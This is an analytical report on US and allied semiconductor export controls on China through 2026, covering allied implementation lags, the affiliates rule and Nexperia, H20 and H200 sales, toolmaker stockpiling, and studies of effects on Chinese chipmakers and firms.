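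The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally restricted the renting of advanced chips in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the licensing area, but it exempts sales to American companies there if the seller reports them.

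### How long the allies took to match each change

The United States could change its chip limits without waiting for allied governments. The foreign direct product rule already covered chips that TSMC made for Chinese buyers, so TSMC had to follow new limits as soon as BIS set them. For changes to the tool controls, however, Washington mostly relied on the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own versions.

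| American change | Allied response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tool controls, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023; Netherlands, September 2023 | 9 and 11 months |
| More tools, October 2023 | Netherlands and Japan, September 2024 | 11 months |
| More tools and upgrades, December 2024 | Netherlands, April 2025; Japan, May 2025 | 4 and 6 months |
| AI chips, October 2022 | Japan, May 2025, with looser limits | More than two and a half years |

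These dates are for the main corresponding measures, which seldom matched the American ones completely. The United States also sometimes followed its allies. Mondaq describes the American tool controls of October 2023 as an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese lists.

Washington published its October 2023 rules 46 days after the first Dutch tool order took effect, and its December 2024 rules 12 weeks after the Dutch and Japanese revisions of September 2024. The allies' rules were therefore out of date again soon after catching up, and Chinese buyers had months to order machines while those rules lagged. CSIS says that slow allied implementation helped SMIC obtain the equipment for Huawei's 7 nm phone chip.

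The allies responded to the yearly revisions faster in 2025 than before. Their resistance was mainly to American pressure for new kinds of control, such as a ban on servicing, not to longer equipment lists.

### The argument over steady tightening

The strongest argument for frequent revision is that sellers adapt quickly. Nvidia needed about a month to announce the A800, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to stop it. Companies asked for more notice of new rules, but BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

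A credible threat of revision can also discourage redesigns. A company will spend less on designing a chip for China if it expects to sell it for only a few months. When the Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for chips and components it could no longer use. The risk of a similar loss gives companies a reason to design chips well below the limit.

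But regular updates also help buyers predict when to stockpile. Gupta and colleagues note that Chinese companies buy more whenever they expect new restrictions. The rules also became very complicated. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 version, and that other companies might therefore break it by accident or refuse legal sales. BIS disagreed, but said that focused controls can be more complex than broad ones. It had chosen narrow limits to protect ordinary trade, which left more gaps to fix later.

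Lost sales are another cost. CSIS argues that the controls reduce the revenue American and allied companies need for research, and encourage China to develop its own technology. Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand", and that American investment in innovation mattered more. She still saw some use in the controls, but her view of them was much more modest than Sullivan's in 2022.

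The development of Chinese substitutes is a weak reason for tightening controls. BIS said it had meant to control "key gateway items" that China needed but could not make. Once a Chinese company makes a good substitute, a licence requirement for the American version mainly protects that company from competition. The logical response would be to remove the control or restrict the inputs the Chinese company still imports. BIS tried the second approach in December 2024, when it restricted high-bandwidth memory and the tools for making it.

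### Minerals, affiliates and Nexperia

China's responses also became stronger over time. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron. That August Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli foundry Tower after Chinese regulators failed to approve it. China also began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium. In December 2024, after new American chip rules, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

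The largest confrontation followed the affiliates rule of September 2025. Its 50 percent test adds up the stakes of all listed owners, so it covers a supplier that is 30 percent owned by one listed company and 20 percent owned by another. BIS would no longer have to find and list every subsidiary, but exporters would have to investigate the ownership of every customer.

On 9 October China announced its own controls on foreign-made goods, which would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A $10 million machine could need one if it contained $10,000 of these materials. China had copied the principle of the American de minimis rule, whose threshold is usually 25 percent.

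Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of October, before the Chinese measure took effect. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its new rare-earth controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it that day until 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS has neither withdrawn nor changed the rule, so it will take effect again automatically unless BIS acts again.

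The affiliates rule had already contributed to a crisis in the Netherlands. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and appliances, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2024. The rule would therefore have covered Nexperia. On 30 September 2025, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power over the company's major decisions. It said it feared that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe.

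A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive in early October. According to court documents, American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but the timing made Beijing doubt this. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's products, and carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. After the truce, China began to allow exports again, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

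Nexperia's chips were far below the thresholds for advanced chips. A rule meant to stop listed companies from evading controls had helped draw an ally into a dispute over ordinary car parts, and the ally's industry suffered much of the harm.

### What happened when the tightening slowed

The second Trump administration still tightened some controls. It blacklisted dozens of Chinese organisations in March 2025 and began requiring licences for the H20 chip in April. But in July it said it would allow H20 sales again, and in August it agreed to allow them in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. After the October truce, according to The Business Times, the two governments had a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals.

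In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20, and more memory. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips before export.

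American controls do not appear to have been the main obstacle to Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, since Chinese companies did not buy them as fast as Nvidia could supply them. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

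Beijing was limiting imports to help Chinese chipmakers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending in October. If that covered all 600,000, it would be only $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200, so either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other periods or the count is too high. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

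By 2026, the Chinese government was itself willing to keep American chips out of the country, which weakens the argument that relaxing controls would slow China's switch to domestic suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American chips out of China helped their Chinese competitors. Years of American controls may have made the Chinese government more determined to exclude the chips, but lifting some of those controls did not restore the old market.

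The period is a poor test of whether fixed controls lose their effect over time, because Washington was relaxing its chip limits rather than leaving them unchanged. But the gaps did not close by themselves, and Chinese companies kept renting computing power abroad until Washington acted in November 2026. Meanwhile, the Dutch, Japanese and EU control lists continued to grow, so the pause in Washington gave allies time to catch up on equipment controls.

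Trump has since suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This would return to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. The rules would still need regular revisions, but those revisions would raise the limits.

The restrictions on renting strained the truce. China's commerce ministry said they violated understandings between Trump and Xi, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027.

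## What the controls did to China's chip industry and to the toolmakers

The evidence is better on what toolmakers sold and what Chinese fabs now make than on how much export controls affected either. Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls, and much else changed at the same time. In 2023 the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect while Beijing was subsidising new fabs, chipmakers elsewhere were cutting their spending on machines, and demand for AI chips was growing rapidly. Any of these could help explain why Chinese fabs bought more foreign machines that year.

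### The toolmakers' sales and stockpiling

CSIS used company accounts to compare revenue in China with revenue elsewhere from 2016 to 2024 for the five toolmakers and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing machines. The 2024 figures are partly estimates. The three American firms' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year. ASML and the two Japanese firms also did better in China than elsewhere.

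ASML's machine sales in China were worth roughly €1.6 billion a year when its EUV sale stalled. By 2025 its Chinese revenue, including servicing, was nearly €11 billion, about a third of its total revenue. China's share then fell to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026. ASML's sales there probably fell too, because its total revenue would have had to grow by about 75 percent to keep its Chinese revenue steady.

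According to CSIS, the earlier boom in tool sales to China most likely came from customers stockpiling before Washington's yearly updates to the export controls. In August 2024, a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers, a month after ASML and ASM made similar remarks. Many of the machines had probably not been installed yet.

Another possible explanation is that the controls had little effect. Most of the machines that Chinese fabs wanted were still legal, and the fabs bought more because they were expanding. If expansion alone explained the purchases, they should have stayed high, whereas stockpiling implies a later fall. ASML's 2026 figures fit stockpiling better, although tighter Dutch licensing could also have reduced its sales.

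Stockpiling is not evidence that the controls worked. Suppose a fab plans to buy 10 machines a year from 2023 to 2026 but expects a ban in 2025, so it buys all 40 in the first two years. At the end of 2026 it has as many machines as it would have had anyway, and has had some of them for longer. The ban starts to limit the fab when it needs a 41st machine, a newer model or a spare part it did not stockpile.

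American toolmakers also moved production for China out of the United States. CSIS compared the three firms' equipment sales in China with official figures for equipment exports from the United States. The firms sold $1.10 in China for every dollar of those exports in 2016, and $3.10 in 2024. KLA and Applied Materials have expanded their factories in Singapore, and Lam's largest is in Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that firms originally moved production largely as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to shipments from the United States. More recently, Chinese customers have demanded that suppliers remove American citizens from their supply chains.

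The evidence is mixed on whether lost business damaged American innovation. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm. Companies affected by the October 2022 rules increased their research spending and patenting more than a comparison group did, though CSIS suggests the AI boom's demand for their products could explain this. Suppliers that didn't benefit from the boom may have had more trouble. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, reports that American firms whose Chinese customers came under controls did not find new customers at home or in allied countries in the following three years.

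### What trade statistics show

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) try to isolate the effect of American controls. They use monthly data on exports of 32 categories of chips, wafers and equipment from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. The study covers only rules that applied to all of China, not Entity List designations.

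The method is a "triple difference". Suppose Japan's exports of controlled equipment rise by 80 percent to China but only 20 percent to other countries. Exports to China have then grown by 50 percent relative to other destinations (1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5). If Japan's exports of uncontrolled chip goods also rise by 25 percent to China but stay flat elsewhere, part of that growth reflects general Chinese demand. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives 1.2, an estimated effect of 20 percent.

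| Exporter | Goods | Estimated effect on exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips | Down 22% |
| United States | Equipment | No significant change |
| The other six together | Equipment | Up 66% |
| EU | Equipment | Up 139% |
| Singapore | Equipment | Up 94% |
| Japan | Equipment | Up 65% |
| Taiwan | Equipment | Down 38% |
| Taiwan | Chips | Down 26% |

The 66 percent increase is worth about $11.5 billion a year. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that China turned to other suppliers, which partly undermined the American policy. The increase shrinks to about 37 percent but remains statistically significant in a stricter test that accounts for changes in Chinese demand for broader product groups.

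Like the Select Committee's sales figures, the EU's increase is weak evidence of backfilling, because ASML's lithography machines have no American competitor. Some of Singapore's exports must come from KLA's and Applied Materials' factories there, so the "other suppliers" may include American firms. Japan's increase is the most plausible case of backfilling, because it includes Tokyo Electron's sales.

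Chinese buyers were probably rushing to beat the allied rules as well as replacing American machines. The increase became strong in June 2023, about eight months after the October 2022 rules but only weeks before the Japanese controls took effect and three months before the Dutch ones. The study cannot separate the two motives, and its customs categories combine controlled machines with similar uncontrolled ones.

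The fall in American chip exports is less certain, since it just misses the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that it is equivalent to a 4.3 percent export tax, assuming that each 1 percent increase in price reduces exports by 5 percent (21.6 ÷ 5). The average effect is small, even though the rules banned Nvidia's best chips, because the customs categories also contain many ordinary chips that remained legal.

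### What Chinese fabs can make without EUV

SMIC has continued to advance using immersion DUV machines and repeated exposures. In October 2023 Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, predicted that SMIC could move from 7 nm to 5 nm chips with the same equipment, according to CSIS. He seems to have been right, although estimates from 2026 suggest that as few as 20 percent of its 5 nm chips work.

Each extra exposure brings more etching, cleaning and alignment, and so more chances to ruin a chip. Large chips suffer most because each is more likely to contain a defect. A simple formula shows the effect:

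share of working chips = e^(−defects per square centimetre × chip area)

With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 74 percent of 1-square-centimetre phone processors would work, but only about 17 percent of 6-square-centimetre AI dies. The numbers are illustrative, and manufacturers can sell some faulty chips with the damaged parts switched off. But the difference in yield helps explain why the loss of EUV is a bigger problem for Huawei's AI processors than for its phones.

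Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 800,000. The range may partly depend on how many processors Huawei was still building from TSMC dies obtained through shell companies. Huawei's 2026 target for one model, the Ascend 950PR, was about 750,000 units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). SMIC makes the chip on a 7 nm-class process without EUV. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, and demand to exceed what it could produce.

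SMIC wants to increase its combined 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei is adding two fabs of its own. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the launch of its next AI chip to early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei chips in one data centre to run its models. But leading Chinese AI companies still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training.

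### Memory as the bottleneck

Huawei and its Chinese competitors also need high-bandwidth memory, but sales to China by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have been restricted since December 2024. Chinese chipmakers have been buying it through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in 2026 as memory costs rose, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

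CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is trying to fill the gap with HBM3E, the generation that made up most of the world's high-bandwidth memory sales in mid-2026. In October only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said the chips' performance was also closer to that of the previous generation.

Accounts of CXMT's progress since then differ. *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a blog post, cites a Morgan Stanley report that CXMT began mass production in November with a yield of about 40 percent. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) said that month that no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that CXMT was reportedly in "risk production", an early run before the process is fully qualified. Both could be describing the same small initial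 run. Even at a 40 percent yield, CXMT would need 1.75 times as many chips as SK Hynix for the same output.

The controls have held back ordinary memory much less. CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5 percent to 9 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and YMTC ranked third in NAND shipments in the second quarter, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). High prices raised every memory maker's revenue that year but do not explain why CXMT's share grew.

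CXMT is also well past the 18 nm limit that Washington set for DRAM in 2022. TechInsights measured features of 14.8 nm on CXMT's fourth-generation chips, and the company says its fifth generation has reached just under 12 nm by using quadruple patterning instead of EUV. The 2022 rules were meant to keep China from producing DRAM this advanced, and in that respect they failed.

### Chinese lithography machines

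Lithography is still the weakest part of China's equipment industry. The state-run Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment said in 2023 that it would start delivering a machine for 28 nm chips. Yet Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:1980i nearly tripled in 2024, which suggests that fabs did not see the Chinese machine as a good enough substitute. In 2025 SMIC was reportedly still testing a Chinese DUV prototype, and the head of Zeiss's chip division estimates that a Chinese EUV machine is about 15 years away.

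### Did the controls speed up substitution?

China wanted to replace foreign chipmaking equipment long before the United States restricted it. A technical roadmap for its Made in China 2025 industrial policy, published in September 2015, set targets including:

- Chinese suppliers providing half of the process equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips by 2020
- 30 percent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips by 2025
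- a Chinese immersion DUV machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030.

In September 2024 Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS argues that this pattern reflects how difficult each technology is, not how strictly the United States controlled it.

Its main comparison is with solar cells. Washington did not restrict the machines that make them, yet China came to dominate production of both the cells and the machines. One Chinese company, Naura, is a leading supplier of equipment for both solar cells and chips. The solar case shows that China can replace foreign suppliers without export controls to push it, but controls could still affect how quickly it does so. Solar equipment is much simpler than chipmaking equipment, and China might have caught up even faster under pressure.

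YMTC is better evidence that the controls mattered. In 2019 it began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on it full-time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it had seen what happened to ZTE. The controls on other companies therefore created demand for Chinese tools before YMTC lost access to American ones. When the restrictions reached YMTC, it reportedly laid off 10 percent of its staff, though it has since recovered.

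Research spending by Chinese toolmakers is harder to interpret. CSIS collected figures from the eight largest listed firms and found that spending grew very rapidly both before and after the controls began, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS suggests that the early controls made China keener to build its own tools but left foreign help available, while the 2022 rules made that help harder to get. The slowdown could also have come from stockpiling, since fabs that stockpile foreign machines need fewer Chinese ones. The data leave out Huawei's toolmaking companies, which may be among the most important.

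The market has changed considerably since that study. In 2023 Chinese firms supplied 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6 percent of what fabs in China bought. Bernstein put the latter share at about 15 percent. If that figure is comparable with Bernstein's later estimates of under a tenth for 2021 and over a quarter for 2026, the share rose by at least 2.5 percentage points a year before 2023 and by more than 3 points a year afterwards. This is a modest acceleration at most, and the end of the stockpiling boom would have raised the share even if Chinese toolmakers' sales had grown no faster.

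China has gone further in replacing foreign AI chips with its own. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. American controls created much of the opening for these suppliers, but Beijing's own limits on Nvidia imports widened it.

### Studies of Chinese firms

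Economists have also compared Chinese firms that came under controls with similar firms that did not. The best-designed of these studies, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), concerns an older rule. In 2006 BIS published a draft list of goods that would need a licence if they were going to the Chinese military, and it removed some of them before the rule took effect in 2007. The study compares Chinese importers of the 59 product categories that stayed on the list with importers of the 18 that BIS removed.

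Affected firms increased their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications for the restricted technologies more than quadrupled. The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by more than half, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American sales.

This is good evidence that controls can stimulate innovation, but it may overstate the effect. BIS dropped goods partly because other countries also sold them, so importers of those goods had less reason to develop their own. The rule was also much narrower than the chip controls, which restrict the tools and parts a Chinese company would need to build a substitute.

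Studies disagree about how the Entity List affected innovation at listed firms. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched 182 listed firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced the number and quality of a firm's patents. The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. In *Export controls and innovation performance*, Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) also used matched firms but found that listing stimulated innovation. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because a firm can file more of them without making a better machine.

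Studies agree more that listed firms' Chinese suppliers benefit. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in the fields that supply technology to sanctioned ones. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a study of share prices, found that when the United States listed a Chinese company, its Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.5 percent relative to what investors would otherwise have expected, while its American suppliers' shares lost 2.9 percent. This suggests that listing SMIC hurts the company but helps the Chinese toolmakers that supply it, such as Naura.

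Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed 149 listed firms and estimated that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. They found no significant effect on solvency, but they included only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excludes any that quickly went bankrupt. The firms came from many industries and had average revenue of about ¥700 million (roughly $100 million) before listing. These findings may not apply to giants such as Huawei and SMIC, which can count on much more state support.

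### American and allied effects

Some of these effects clearly belong to one government's rules, while others needed both.

| Effect | Main cause |
|---|---|
| SMIC and CXMT have to work without EUV | Dutch licensing, under American pressure |
| Chinese orders for ASML's two newest immersion models fell to zero in 2024 | Dutch licensing, under American pressure |
| Huawei lost legal access to TSMC's factories | American foreign direct product rule |
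| Chinese AI chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory | American foreign direct product rule, and CXMT's lack of EUV |
| American toolmakers sold less to listed firms | American Entity List |
| American toolmakers supplied more of the Chinese market from Asia | American rules |
| Chinese fabs rushed to buy Dutch and Japanese machines in 2023 | American rules already in force, and allied rules still to come |

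Some early damage to Chinese fabs came from American rules alone. In February 2023, before that year's Japanese and Dutch controls took effect, SMIC warned that a new $7.6 billion plant might start mass production one or two quarters late because it could not get key equipment.

The effect of Japan's rules is the hardest to detect, because published sales figures combine the specialised machines Japan controlled with the general-purpose tools it did not. Japan's most important contribution may have been to prevent sales that nobody can count, because a Chinese fab that could not buy a new immersion machine from ASML could not buy one from Nikon instead without a licence.
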